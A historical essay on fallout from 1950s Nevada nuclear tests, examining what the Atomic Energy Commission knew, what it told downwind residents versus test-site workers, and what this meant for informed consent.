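# Secrecy and official reassurance in nuclear testing, and what they did to informed consent

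## What were people exposed to, and what is informed consent?

From January 1951 to July 1962, the United States exploded nuclear weapons in the open air over the Nevada desert. The wind carried radioactive dust across ranches and small towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona and, more thinly, over the rest of the country. One agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), fired the bombs, measured the dust and told people nearby whether it could hurt them. Residents and officials argued over the accuracy of that information almost from the start, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests* (1999). By the late 1970s, hundreds of people had filed damage claims against the government, most of them over cancer. The argument involves both physics and informed consent, an idea from medical ethics.

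### The agency and the tests

Congress created the AEC in 1946 to transfer control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian agency. The AEC operated from January 1947 until early 1975. It built and tested the country's nuclear weapons, promoted atomic energy and set the safety rules for both. In December 1950, President Truman approved its Nevada test site, on part of an Air Force gunnery range about 65 miles northwest of Las Vegas. An aircraft dropped the first bomb there on 27 January 1951.

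The U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015), includes 928 tests at the site, 100 of them in the atmosphere. Other counts are slightly lower. The 100 include a few "safety experiments" on the surface, which checked whether a weapon would produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. Some of these had no nuclear yield. All but a handful of the tests before September 1961 released radioactivity that instruments detected beyond the site boundary.

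### How a bomb makes fallout

A fission bomb splits uranium or plutonium nuclei into fragments that form a mixture of more than 300 isotopes (varieties of atom), most of them radioactive. The mixture weighs only about two ounces per kiloton of yield (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). The amount that lands on people downwind depends largely on what the material sticks to.

When a bomb explodes high in the air, the fireball never touches the ground. The vaporised fragments condense into particles no more than about 20 micrometres across, so light that they drift for a long time, spread over a huge area and lose most of their radioactivity before they settle. When the burst is low, the fireball sucks up soil, and the fragments condense onto grains that can be several millimetres wide. The heavier grains start to fall before the cloud has finished rising and reach the ground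 within a day, while they are still intensely radioactive. After a burst on the ground, 40 to 70 per cent of the radioactivity comes down in this early fallout. These figures come from the chapter *Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout* in Glasstone and Dolan's government handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977). According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study for Congress, fallout is also far greater once the fireball touches the ground.

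This is why towers mattered. In May 1953 the AEC fired two bombs of similar size eleven days apart. An aircraft dropped the first, a 27-kiloton bomb code-named Encore, which burst 2,423 feet above the ground. The second, a 32-kiloton bomb code-named Harry, sat on a 300-foot tower. A fireball of that size reaches the ground from 300 feet but not from 2,400, and on a tower shot it also engulfs the steel tower. Seven of the eleven Nevada shots that spring were fired from towers. The AEC later built some towers as high as 500 feet, and in 1957 it hung thirteen bombs from balloons, up to 1,500 feet above the ground.

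Detonating bombs at a greater height reduced the fallout near the site but did not remove the hazard farther away. Elements that vaporise easily, such as iodine, condense late, after the large grains have fallen out, so they attach to finer particles and travel farther. This is probably part of the reason some counties in Idaho, Montana and Missouri, hundreds of miles from any test tower, were among those with the highest doses from iodine.

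### Doses from outside and inside the body

Documents from the 1950s give exposure in roentgens (r), a unit of the electric charge that gamma rays or X-rays release in air. The rad measures the energy a body absorbs, and one rad is 100 ergs per gram of tissue. For gamma rays from fallout, the two units are nearly equal, so a reader can treat them as the same. Modern studies use the gray, which is 100 rad, or the milligray (mGy), which is a tenth of a rad.

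A half-life is the time in which half the atoms of a radioactive substance decay. Fresh fallout mixes hundreds of substances with half-lives from seconds to decades, so it has no single half-life, and Glasstone and Dolan's handbook gives a rule of thumb instead. For every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, the dose rate falls by a factor of ten. If the rate one hour after the burst is *R*₁, the rate after *t* hours is roughly

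*R*(*t*) = *R*₁ × *t*^(−1.2)

so that it drops to a tenth after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. Suppose the dust arrives six hours after the shot and gives one rad an hour at that moment. Someone who stayed outdoors would take in about 9 rad over the first day, 12 over two days and 16 over five. More than half of the five-day dose comes on day one. A warning to stay inside is therefore worth a great deal in the first hours and not much by the weekend.

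That calculation covers only gamma rays from dust on the ground, roofs and clothes. People also breathe in fallout and, more importantly, eat and drink it. The main hazard in the weeks after a test is iodine-131, which has a half-life of about eight days. It settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and the iodine passes into their milk and collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink it. After eight weeks less than one per cent of the iodine is left, so it does nearly all its harm in the first month.

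Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years, and the body stores it in bone because it behaves chemically like calcium. It mattered most for worldwide fallout, which stays in circulation long after the iodine has decayed.

In 1983 Congress ordered a reconstruction of the iodine doses, which the National Cancer Institute published in 1997. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Summary of the National Cancer Institute Report* gives an average thyroid dose of 20 mGy, or 2 rad, for about 160 million Americans. In the worst-hit counties the average was 50 to 160 mGy. Children between three months and five years old received at least ten times the dose adults did from milk, because they drank a lot of it and had small thyroids. For a typical Salt Lake City family who drank local milk, the institute's model estimates 17 mGy for the father over the whole period of testing and 130 mGy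 for a child born in October 1951. The few people who drank goats' milk may have taken in 10 to 20 times as much radioactive iodine as neighbours who drank the same amount of cows' milk.

These numbers are estimates. Scientists in the 1950s had fallout readings from fewer than 100 places in the whole country, and their instruments measured total radioactivity, not iodine separately. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council accepted the national average as about right but thought the county figures were too uncertain to determine any one person's dose.

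### Injury now and cancer later

Radiation harms people in two ways, and much of the later quarrel comes from running them together.

Acute radiation injury follows a large dose in a short time. The dose kills cells faster than the body can replace them, and symptoms such as nausea, hair loss, bleeding and infection appear within hours or weeks. Few people become ill below roughly 100 rad to the whole body, but at around 400 rad about half die without treatment. This was the harm the world had seen in 1945. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* notes that radiation sickness was frequent among the survivors in Japan, where both bombs burst high in the air and most of the radiation came directly from the explosion.

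Cancer differs in almost every respect that bears on consent. A smaller dose damages some cells without killing them, and the person feels nothing. A tumour may appear ten or forty years later, though usually none ever does. A larger dose makes the cancer more likely but not more severe. Doctors cannot tell a thyroid cancer caused by radiation from one that would have occurred anyway.

About 0.64 per cent of American women develop thyroid cancer at some point. For a girl who received the same dose as the Salt Lake City child, the lifetime risk rises to roughly 1.1 per cent. This calculation uses the risk figures behind the institute's central estimate and treats the whole 130 mGy as if it had arrived before the age of five. The increase amounts to about one extra case among every two hundred such girls, which no family or family doctor would notice. For the whole country, the institute's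 central estimate is 49,000 extra thyroid cancers, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000.

The upper end of the estimate is doubtful. Much of the estimate rests on assumptions, mainly that risk rises in a straight line from the smallest dose and that a dose from iodine inside the gland is about two-thirds as harmful as the same dose of X-rays. If it were only a tenth as harmful, the central figure would fall to 7,500. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council found little sign of an increase in cancer registries and thought the true number was probably in the lower part of the range. They added that this kind of cancer is rarely fatal, with nine in ten patients alive thirty years after diagnosis. But they judged that the exposure had been enough to cause some cancers, and that more than half of these had yet to appear in 1999.

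A statement that fallout had injured no one could therefore be true of burns and radiation sickness when an official made it, yet give no information about cancer. Official statements often addressed only the immediate injuries. Residents could not check the cancer risk for themselves, because they could not see or feel the radiation and its effects, if any, were decades away, so they depended on people with instruments for any information.

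### Informed consent

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives freely after being told, and understanding, what matters to the decision. Writers on medical ethics usually divide it into five elements.

*Disclosure* means that whoever proposes to do something risky explains what they will do and why, the harms they can foresee, and the alternatives, including doing nothing. *Understanding* means that the listener grasps what was disclosed. A rancher who hears that his town received two roentgens, but has no idea whether that is a lot, has had some disclosure without understanding. *Voluntariness* means that nobody has forced or rigged the choice. Lies undermine voluntariness as well as disclosure, because someone who controls what people believe can steer what they choose. *Competence* is the capacity to make the decision. Small children, who took the largest doses from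 milk, lack it, so for them the question is what their parents knew. *Authorisation* means actually saying yes, and neither staying silent nor continuing to live in the area counts as doing so.

The phrase "informed consent" first appears in American case law in a California malpractice suit of 1957, a few years after the Nevada tests began, but the idea is older. In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg gave their verdict on 23 defendants, most of them doctors, charged over experiments on concentration camp prisoners and other crimes. The judgment set out ten conditions for acceptable research on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." Under the Code the subject must have the legal capacity to consent and must be free of force, fraud, deceit and duress. The researcher must explain the experiment's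 nature, length, purpose and methods, and every hazard that one could reasonably expect, and cannot delegate the duty of making sure that the consent is adequate. Consent alone does not make an experiment acceptable, because the other conditions require, among other things, that the risk stay in proportion to the importance of the problem and that the subject be able to stop.

The Nuremberg Code was part of a court's judgment, not an American statute. More importantly here, the judges wrote it for research, where the researcher can ask an identifiable subject for consent. Refusing protects that subject, whether the experiment goes ahead with someone else or does not happen.

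Families downwind of a test site were in a different position, and it is hard to call them research subjects in the Code's sense. The AEC was experimenting on bombs, and although it tracked where the fallout went from the first tests onward, studies of the fallout's effects on people's health came much later. Nobody enrolled the residents, and the wind on the morning of a test determined who was exposed. One household's refusal could be honoured only by cancelling the test or moving the household. People disagree about whether consent is the right standard for a risk that falls on whole counties at once.

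People who cannot stop a nuclear test can still use information about it to protect themselves. In *Allen v. United States*, a suit in the federal court in Utah that joined the claims of 1,192 people, Jenkins (1984) described the case as being about what duty, if any, the government had to tell its people what it knew or should have known about the dangers. (He ruled for some of the plaintiffs, but an appeals court reversed that judgment, holding that the law shielded the government from such claims.) The plaintiffs complained that the government had not informed them of the dangers and, separately, that it had not told them how to avoid or reduce those dangers. The second complaint does not depend on a right to stop a test. Young children who drank no cows' milk received about a tenth of the usual thyroid dose, and a parent who knew about the iodine could have stopped serving fresh milk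 for a month. It is less clear whether the AEC could have given that advice at the time, since scientists in the 1950s did not fully recognise the harm iodine-131 could do.

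## What did the Atomic Energy Commission know about Nevada fallout by 1954?

On 17 February 1954 the AEC's commissioners considered a report by a committee of their own officials and scientists. The committee wanted bomb tests in Nevada to continue, but it also told the commissioners that eleven of the shots so far had presented "a significant hazard" to people and livestock, and that the agency had not told the public enough about the danger. So the AEC's leaders knew the main facts about radiation from fallout on the ground. They knew much less about how much fallout residents were eating, drinking and breathing in, partly because the agency had made little effort to measure it.

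Much of the evidence comes from Judge Jenkins's 1984 opinion in *Allen v. United States*, which quotes the AEC's internal papers at length. Jenkins chose the quotations to explain why he had found the AEC negligent. The appeals court reversed his decision in 1987 on the ground of government immunity alone. It did not decide whether the AEC had been careless or had caused anyone's cancer, and one appeal judge, McKay, wrote that the record fully supported the trial findings. The court did correct Jenkins on one document, the safety plan for the first test series.

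### The 25-roentgen rule of 1951

That series, code-named Ranger, ran from January to February 1951. Its planners assumed that anyone living nearby could take "external exposure up to 25 r without danger", which they compared to a moderately thorough X-ray examination. Between 25 and 50 r, they would consider asking people to stay indoors, change clothes and bathe. Above 50 r, they would consider evacuation, but only if they firmly believed it was essential.

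These doses were counted over the four weeks after a shot. In that time a test worker at the usual limit of 0.3 r a week could receive 1.2 r, and needed advance permission for any single exposure above 0.6 r. A ranch family could therefore receive about twenty times a worker's four-week limit before the plan called for any action.

The planners had in mind "the somewhat delicate public-relations aspect of the affair", and they wanted no drastic step that might disturb people unless it would save them from almost certain damage. By damage they evidently meant acute injury, since 25 r is roughly the dose at which doctors can first detect any effect on the body. The plan had no figure for cancer. The 25 r level was a trigger for action. Nobody intended to give residents that much, and the planners expected nothing close to it. They also saw that most of the exposure would come in the first 12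 to 24 hours, so an evacuation would probably start too late to help, but they did not conclude that people should be warned beforehand.

Jenkins treated the 25 r rule as if staff at the test site had devised it themselves, against AEC policy. Judge Logan, writing for the appeals court, corrected him and pointed out that the passage came from the official operations plan for Ranger, and that the AEC reviewed and adopted such plans. The correction weakened the legal case because it removed the only apparent example of staff disobeying the agency. It also means that the AEC itself began its Nevada tests with a 25 r rule for the public.

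The policy soon tightened, and plans for later test series aimed to keep residents' exposure within the workers' limit of 3.9 r in thirteen weeks. On 28 May 1953 General Kenneth Fields of the AEC told military officials that the agency had "no right to subject the public to the radiation permitted for its own employees". But according to Jenkins, the rules in the field often didn't require anyone to wash cars or food, or to give a special warning, until the projected exposure at a place passed 10 r, well above the workers' limit.

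### "No threshold to significant injury"

The committee that reported in 1954 started work before the heavy fallout of spring 1953. The agenda for a January 1953 meeting already included the radiation hazard to the public and people's attitude to the tests. C. L. Tyler chaired the committee, and its members included Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a meteorologist from the Weather Bureau and the AEC's information chief. The medical member was John Bugher, a physician who directed the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine.

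In September 1953, Bugher's *Interpretation of the Standards of Radiological Exposure* (1953) set out for his colleagues how much radiation the public should have to accept. It first distinguished workers, who are adults and accept exposure as part of a job for a limited number of years, from residents, who include pregnant women and young children and receive fallout "through no desire of their own". That spring, radiation authorities in the United States, Britain and Canada had agreed that the limit for large populations might need to be as low as a tenth of the limit for workers.

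Bugher started from the 0.3 r a week that a worker could receive, which comes to a little over 15 r a year. Dividing that by five gives 3 r, but the test organisation was already using 3.9 r, so he settled on that as the yearly figure for residents, about a quarter of the workers' total. He admitted that a considerable number of authorities might think the reduction too small.

The AEC's senior medical official also wrote to the committee that there was "no threshold to significant injury in this field", meaning that he knew of no dose below which no harm occurs. In the same sentence he stated with "considerable certainty" that nobody taking part in the tests would suffer significant injury at the workers' limit, and probably not at two or three times that limit. These statements are in tension, but he probably meant that the chance of harm to any one person was very small but did not disappear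 at low doses. He said the AEC should keep to the limits partly because deliberately departing from them would weaken its position in court.

The committee adopted this passage but, in the version Jenkins quotes, left out the words that limited Bugher's assurance to people "participating in test operations". The assurance now covered any individual "at these levels", which extended a judgement about working adults to everyone, including small children. The practical difference was smaller than the wording suggests, because the proposed limit for residents was stricter than the limit for workers, but the committee gave no separate evidence about children.

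### Eleven hazardous shots

The committee listed the highest gamma exposure that monitors had found or projected for each of the eleven shots. The figures are for "infinite exposure", the total a person would receive by staying outdoors at that spot forever. For dust that lands six hours after a shot, roughly half of the total comes in the first week.

| Date | Shot | Yield (kilotons) | Position | Highest infinite exposure (r) |
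|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1951 | Sugar | 1.2 | Surface | 27 |
| 29 November 1951 | Uncle | 1.2 | Buried, leaving a crater | 18 |
| 7 May 1952 | Easy | 12 | 300-foot tower | 15 |
| 25 May 1952 | Fox | 11 | 300-foot tower | 2 |
| 1 June 1952 | George | 15 | 300-foot tower | 6 |
| 5 June 1952 | How | 14 | 300-foot tower | 3 |
| 17 March 1953 | Annie | 16 | 300-foot tower | 6 |
| 24 March 1953 | Nancy | 24 | 300-foot tower | 5 |
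| 18 April 1953 | Badger | 23 | 300-foot tower | 7 |
| 25 April 1953 | Simon | 43 | 300-foot tower | 15 |
| 19 May 1953 | Harry | 32 | 300-foot tower | 12.5 |

The committee stated that none of the hot spots in the table fell on an inhabited place, but the edges of the heavy fallout did, giving several roentgens to St. George, Hurricane, Kanab and Orderville in Utah and Bunkerville in Nevada. Every shot in the table was on a tower, on the ground or buried in it, and the two smallest bombs produced the worst hot spots. The AEC thus had good evidence by late 1951 that the height of a burst affected fallout more than its size did. Across the eleven shots, the committee found only two occasions, Nancy and Harry, on which monitors advised residents to stay indoors.

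Before the 1953 series, the AEC had decided to announce fallout levels after each shot. It dropped the plan after the second shot, Nancy, when early readings for the Nevada settlement of Lincoln Mine came close to the maximum permissible level. For the rest of the series, its statements contained only reassurances. The committee traced the problem to how officials had prepared. They had planned their public explanations around a maximum of 3 r, the highest level that the 1952 series had approached, and had "no firm basis" for explaining exposures above it. The AEC later published exposure levels in its fourteenth semiannual report, but by then it was too late for families to act on them.

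*Downwind in Utah* (Utah State Archives, 2015) reports that a similar plan to tell ranchers how much fallout had landed near their animals also failed, in the same year that veterinarians investigating sheep deaths near Cedar City suspected radiation.

### The fear of panic

Test managers several times considered warning the region about probable fallout, but decided against it because, the committee wrote, they thought the public understood too little and "the panic potential was too great". The committee knew of one exception, at Groom Mine, close to the test site. The AEC had publicised that case itself. TIME's *Science* column reported that in early 1952 the agency warned eleven people at the mine to leave, then found too little dust to hurt anyone. Other families may have had similar help. Gordon Dunning, an AEC technical adviser, later recalled that on the day before a shot, staff sometimes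 moved people who lived near the site and paid them for the inconvenience, though he did not give dates.

Jenkins noticed that the reasoning was circular. The AEC had done little to educate residents about fallout, then gave their lack of education as the reason for not warning them.

It is hard to know whether people would have panicked. Utah History to Go's *Nuclear Testing and the Downwinders* reports that Scott Matheson, who lived in southern Utah at the time and later became governor, did not remember anyone being very upset by the 1953 tests. That is weak evidence, since he was talking about flashes and bangs, and people who had heard mostly reassurance had little reason to be upset. Better evidence comes from 1957, when monitors asked everyone in Alamo, Nevada, about 300 people, to wear film badges, which measure radiation dose. The monitors estimated that 99 per cent cooperated.

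The AEC's silence itself caused some alarm. Before one of the 1951 shots, the AEC stationed evacuation buses in Caliente without telling anyone why, and the committee recorded "serious public concern". Drivers at roadblocks could not understand why monitors held them up and washed their cars while officials were calling the exposure harmless. The committee observed that drivers did not make such complaints about roadblocks to protect them from the flash of a bomb, because they could see and understand that danger.

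The committee concluded overall that the public, which had to accept some hazard, "has not been adequately informed of the extent and nature of the hazard". People had heard of staying indoors, bathing and evacuating, but did not know when or why they might need to. The AEC had also not properly briefed the local doctors, veterinarians and health officials they might have turned to. Logan's description of the report as "moderately critical" is fair, because the committee was trying to make further tests acceptable. That makes its admissions more convincing, since its members did not want to exaggerate the danger.

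### Shot Harry, 19 May 1953

Frank Butrico, a Public Health Service officer, was the monitor in charge at St. George, a town of about 4,500 people in south-western Utah. His testimony, which Jenkins quotes, is the most detailed account of how the monitoring system worked on a day of heavy fallout.

The AEC fired the Harry test at 5:05 a.m. According to *Protective and Remedial Measures Taken Following Three Incidents of Fallout* (Dunning, 1968), its staff had waited three days for suitable winds. At 6:32 radiation rose quickly at Groom Mine, and monitors asked the few people there to stay inside for just over an hour. From 7:15 roadblocks kept traffic off the highway north-east of Las Vegas, where the level passed 1 r an hour. The cloud was moving toward St. George, a little farther south than forecast. Nobody warned Butrico, who found out at 8:50 when his instruments began to respond.

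Between 9:15 and 9:30 Butrico's meter in the centre of St. George went off the scale, which meant more than 0.35 r an hour. At that rate a resident would receive more in an hour than a worker was normally allowed in a week. Butrico checked the reading and telephoned William Johnson, a radiation safety official at the test site. Johnson told him to take another reading elsewhere and then wait for instructions, "if we do anything at all". Butrico called again at about 9:45. By then the plan was to wash cars and tell people by radio or television to go indoors, but Butrico did not know whether St. George had a radio station. The mayor suggested one in Cedar City and made the arrangements himself. The announcement probably went out at about 10:15, and by 10:30 most people were inside. Hurricane and Kanab, farther east, had no monitors, and nobody tried to reach them.

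Around noon Butrico told Johnson that he was going back to his motel to wash, because he had gone without a hat all morning and was getting high readings from his hair. Johnson agreed. Butrico was also advised to buy new clothes in town and throw away the ones he was wearing. He bought new clothes and took several showers that afternoon. He testified that giving the townspeople the same advice "was not brought up", although anyone outdoors between 8:50 and 10:15 would have had about the same exposure. Looking back, he thought St. George should have received the same advice, but he doubted that it would have worked, because many people had missed the first announcement and some would have ignored a second.

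Dunning gave a different account to a conference in 1968. He quoted a report by Butrico in which the order to take cover came at 9:25, the sheriff contacted the radio station, and most of the town was indoors by 9:40. On that timetable, people were outside in the fallout for 50 minutes, compared with about 100 on the timetable from the trial. Historians still dispute which is right, and *Atmospheric Atomic Testing in Nevada, Shot Harry, and the Agency of Nature* (Rice, 2023) discusses allegations that the AEC's report was false. Butrico's report is the earlier account, and he testified some three decades later, when memory is less reliable. However, he gave the testimony under oath, and it reflected badly on him.

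The two accounts also differ on the radiation level. According to Dunning, monitors at a roadblock near the town read 0.32 r an hour, and an automatic recorder at Dixie College showed about the same. Staff later decided that fallout had contaminated the instruments, which is plausible because dust settles on them. A second team with clean instruments got a corrected value of 0.22 r.

The decay rule from the previous section converts both rates into doses. It puts the total future outdoor exposure at five times the current hourly rate multiplied by the hours since the explosion. A little over four hours after Harry, an hourly rate of 0.22 r gives about 4.6 r and a rate of 0.35 r gives about 7.4 r. The test organisation usually halved such figures, or cut them further, to allow for buildings and weather. Half of the lower figure is close to the 2.5 rads that the AEC later estimated for St.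 George. Half of the higher figure is 3.7 r, just short of the limit that Bugher proposed for a whole year, and the true rate may have been even higher because the needle had gone off the scale. But some of the reading came from dust that blew past without settling, so both results are probably too high.

Residents knew that something had happened. The Iron County Record's *Atomic Winds-Fall-out* (1953) mentioned the request to stay indoors and the washing of cars, and reported that a home-made Geiger counter was still detecting fallout in Cedar City. It called "fall-out" a word as common in southern Utah as the wind. But the newspaper's readers had no way to tell what a Geiger counter reading meant for their children.

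### The case that the doses were harmless

Dunning described the levels at St. George as "well below hazardous amounts". The highest dose he gave for anyone after Harry was about five rads, for two people on a ranch, assuming they stayed there for life. Nobody in any town came near the 25 r at which effects on the body become detectable, and test workers could lawfully receive three times the ranchers' dose every year. He also argued, reasonably, that an evacuation order that morning would have brought people out of homes and schools while the dust was falling most heavily. He conceded that staying indoors had reduced the total gamma dose only a little, though it did keep dust off people's skin and out of their lungs.

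This claim holds up for radiation sickness, but for cancer it went beyond anything officials had measured and did not account for what Bugher had told them about thresholds.

The AEC had no personal doses for most residents. It could tell Bugher how much radiation each of 3,295 participants in the 1953 series had received, because they wore film badges, but only a few residents had ever worn one. Howard Andrews, another member of the committee, argued in September 1953 that badges would not work on the general public, because faulty or misused badges might produce high readings and put the test organisation "in an indefensible position". For the towns, the AEC had quick readings taken near the ground by 37 monitors, all of whom had left within five days of the last shot.

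The larger gap in knowledge was the dose inside the body. Bugher saw no evidence that breathing the dust or drinking contaminated water mattered as long as gamma exposure stayed within the limits. The substances he considered important were two forms of strontium, and he mentioned neither iodine nor milk. This seems to have been an honest mistake that many experts shared, but some of the ignorance was avoidable. In December 1951 Harry Shulte, reporting on air samples from that autumn's tests, had warned that readings from the ground could not show the hazard from breathing the dust. McKay listed, among the trial findings, a decision not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern". Where officials chose not to test for that reason, they could not later cite the lack of bad results as evidence of safety.

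### What the AEC did with the report

The commissioners sent the committee's proposals to two panels of outside advisers, one on biology and medicine and the other on weapons. Their replies are in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Use of the Nevada Proving Grounds* (1954), a staff paper dated 24 June. The biology and medicine panel thought that speed in weapons work was essential to national survival and that the country must accept some risk, but it wanted the risks "frankly and publicly acknowledged". It also asked for research on iodine and a broader study of how fallout moves through food chains, and proposed a maximum of ten tests a year, with no more than three large tower shots. The weapons panel opposed any fixed maximum, and the Commission's staff agreed with the weapons panel.

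The staff recommended yield limits of 1 kiloton at or below the surface, 25 on a 300-foot tower, 50 on a 500-foot tower, and 80 for a bomb dropped from an aircraft, if the fireball did not touch the ground. These limits would have ruled out four of the eleven hazardous shots, including Simon and Harry. They would have allowed Easy, a 12-kiloton shot that left a hot spot of 15 roentgens, so safety still depended heavily on the weather.

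The commissioners considered the paper on 30 June, according to the minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1012* (1954). The paper's rules for future tests covered yields, weather, scheduling and the justification for each shot, but did not require the AEC to tell residents about the risks. The agency relied largely on lectures, films and two booklets, issued in 1955 and 1957, to inform them.

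## What were residents told, and what were workers told?

Staff distributed thousands of copies of a small yellow booklet, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region* (1955), through schools, post offices and motels in southern Nevada and Utah and parts of Arizona and California. Monitors who worked in the towns around the test site in 1955 thought it was the most valuable thing they had to give people, and some residents asked for more copies to hand on. Its green successor, the Commission's *Atomic tests in Nevada* (1957), ran to 59 pages. About 30,000 copies went out through schools, shops, motels, service stations and park staff, and officials also posted it to people who wrote in asking about fallout.

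In February 1957, a month before the green booklet, *Basic Radiological Safety Training Manual* (Wilcox, Coogan and colleagues, 1957) gave test site workers a different account of the same radiation. It was written for employees of the Reynolds Electrical and Engineering Company, the contractor that had run radiation safety at the site since July 1955. In his opinion in *Allen*, Judge Jenkins later compared passages from the manual and the booklets, choosing ones that showed negligence. The full text of the 1955 booklet supports him on the main points but not on all of them.

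### The claims compared

| Subject | Residents, 1955 | Residents, 1957 | Workers, 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small doses | The body "may safely receive" far more than natural radiation, because it repairs the effects almost as fast as they occur | The body "can withstand" far more than natural radiation, for the same reason | Nobody has proved that living tissue tolerates radiation, even at natural levels, so keep exposure as small as possible |
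| Leukaemia and cancer | No mention | Possible delayed effects of "high levels" of radiation | More leukaemia among people whose work exposed them to more than the permissible rate for a long time |
| Shortening of life | No mention | Some evidence from animals and from radiologists, a few of whom may have received 1,000 r, but little knowledge of how much radiation has how much effect | "It is becoming established" that this is a general effect of exposing the whole body |
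| Inherited mutations | Nevada fallout will affect the country no more than natural radiation does in places where it is high | Any dose can cause them, but the average American's dose is tiny | Any dose can cause them, and doses add up over a person's fertile years |
| Fallout inside the body | No explanation, only an assurance that crops and water are safe | A short passage on strontium-90, in amounts that are "very low" | More serious than radiation from outside, because nobody can remove all of it. A full page covers iodine, strontium, caesium and barium |
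| Washing | Wash exposed skin as soon as possible to prevent burns, which are very unlikely away from the site. Otherwise, wait for advice | A monitor might advise bathing and washing hair | Wash thoroughly as a habit, and check with an instrument before leaving a work area |
| Clothes | Brush or change them to prevent burns, or dust them if a monitor advises it | Dust them if a monitor advises it | Wash contaminated clothes three times in hot water and detergent. Tide is "very effective" |

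Some of the difference between what residents and workers were told was fair. The contractor's employees handled contaminated objects, and their manual also taught physics, mathematics and the use of instruments, which a rancher didn't need. The two 1957 documents are also similar on leukaemia, since both connect it with high exposure. The AEC's caution about shortened lives was reasonable because scientists had few figures on the subject.

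The difference over small doses is much harder to defend. In 1955 the AEC told residents that experts accepted 0.3 r a week, for an indefinite number of years, as "without hazard". It added that a person could safely receive, over many years, a total dose that would kill if received within a few minutes. Elsewhere in the booklet, it gave 400 r as the dose that kills half of those exposed. At 0.3 r a week a person reaches 400 r in about 26 years, and no radiation authority would call that safe today. By 1957 the AEC had weakened "may safely receive" to "can withstand". The new wording still suggests that the body comes through unharmed, though workers who read the manual learned that nobody had shown this.

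The workers' manual also explained why a small dose to many people matters. It stated that 2 r to each of 100 people causes as many mutations as 200 r to one person. The AEC estimated that each of the 4,500 people in St. George received 2.5 rads after shot Harry, which by that arithmetic would cause as many mutations as giving 200 r to about 56 people. This does not mean that 56 people fell ill, and later studies of the children of Japanese atomic bomb survivors have found no clear rise in inherited disease. But the same reasoning applies to cancer if the risk rises in proportion to dose. Without that explanation, residents had no way to see how a dose too small to make anyone feel sick could matter to a town.

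### How the reassurance worked

The 1955 booklet opens with a letter from the test manager, who thanks residents as "active participants" in the test programme. He praises them for accepting inconvenience or risk "without fuss, without alarm, and without panic". Near the end, the AEC describes the same exposure as involuntary.

Much of the text between these two passages relies on comparison. The AEC reminded readers that cosmic rays and uranium in the ground had always exposed people to radiation, up to 0.8 r a year in some places, and that patients willingly accept much more from X-rays. The comparison with natural radiation is reassuring only if natural radiation is harmless, and the manual told workers that this was unproven. Patients, unlike residents, agree to their exposure and expect to benefit from it. The AEC also likened radiation to sunshine, which gives a pleasant tan in moderation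 and a burn in excess. This encouraged readers to think they would notice an excessive dose.

The AEC promised readers an appendix on the "very wide difference" between exposures near the test site and exposures that cause sickness. The appendix gives the doses that cause sickness and a planning limit for the public of 3.9 r a year, but not the dose in any town. The AEC had already published exposure levels in a semiannual report, but few readers would have seen it, so the rest had to take the size of the difference on trust.

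The appendix also says that many people severely injured by bomb radiation in Japan "apparently made good recoveries". *Survival Under Atomic Attack*, a 1950 civil-defence booklet from the Executive Office of the President, had offered similar reassurance by comparing the chance of recovering from radiation injury to that of recovering from everyday accidents. But well before 1955 doctors knew that some Japanese survivors had developed leukaemia, and a research commission was counting the cases. A reader who learned only about the recoveries would have assumed that radiation sickness was the whole danger.

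Prospectors were a special problem for the AEC because many owned Geiger counters. The 1955 booklet told readers to expect reports that the counters were "going crazy" and not to let these bother them, because an ordinary counter goes off its scale above 20 milliroentgens (0.02 r) an hour, which is far from hazardous. The booklet was right about the scale. By the decay rule given earlier, a reading of 20 milliroentgens an hour six hours after a shot means a total outdoor exposure of about 0.6 r, however long the person stays. But a counter would also have been off its scale in St. George on the morning of Harry, when the level was at least ten times as high. Anyone with an off-scale counter therefore had good reason to ask for a better measurement, but the AEC had told them only not to worry.

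Local papers passed on the AEC's reassurances. The Iron County Record's *Fallout?* reported that a faint cloud drifted over Cedar City after a large Monday-morning test, and that some residents with Geiger counters believed a lot of fallout had come down. The headline gave the AEC's answer that there was not enough to worry about.

The AEC's film, also called *Atomic Tests in Nevada*, re-enacts the morning of the Harry test. The people of St. George take shelter while a radio announcer tells them, "There is no danger." The narrator later says that the AEC sent them indoors only because it "doesn't take chances on safety". The warning thus became a reason to trust the agency. Film badges sometimes had the same effect. A monitor's 1955 report describes a man in Goldfield, Nevada, who said while changing his badge that there must be "some fine people at the test site", since they took such care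 even in a small place.

### Waiting for a monitor

In 1955 the AEC told readers, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out," and it repeated the advice almost word for word in 1957. It said monitors would let people know if fallout came and explain any necessary precautions. People who thought they had been in fallout were told to contact a monitor.

The trouble with this advice is that the dose builds up fastest at the start. Suppose that dust lands four hours after a shot, all at once. The decay rule then gives these shares of the dose that a person outdoors would receive in the first 24 hours:

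- 14 per cent in the first hour
- 33 per cent in the first three hours
- 52 per cent in the first six hours

After Harry, people in St. George waited between 50 and 100 minutes for a warning. By the same calculation, anyone outdoors for that long had already received between an eighth and a fifth of the first day's outdoor dose. This estimate excludes the dose from airborne dust, some of which never settled, as the cloud passed. It also excludes the dose from dust that people carried indoors in their hair and clothes.

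Residents could not have avoided most of the radiation by acting on their own. Washing does not stop gamma rays from dust on the ground, and wooden houses block only some of them. But washing removes contamination from skin and hair, costs almost nothing, and works best when done early. The manual told workers to lift off loose particles with sticky tape, then wash for two or three minutes with mild soap and warm water. Wilcox and his co-authors also told each worker to take "considerable personal responsibility for his own protection". This advice was not secret. *The Effects of Atomic Weapons*, a handbook on public sale since 1950, recommended soap and detergent for removing contamination.

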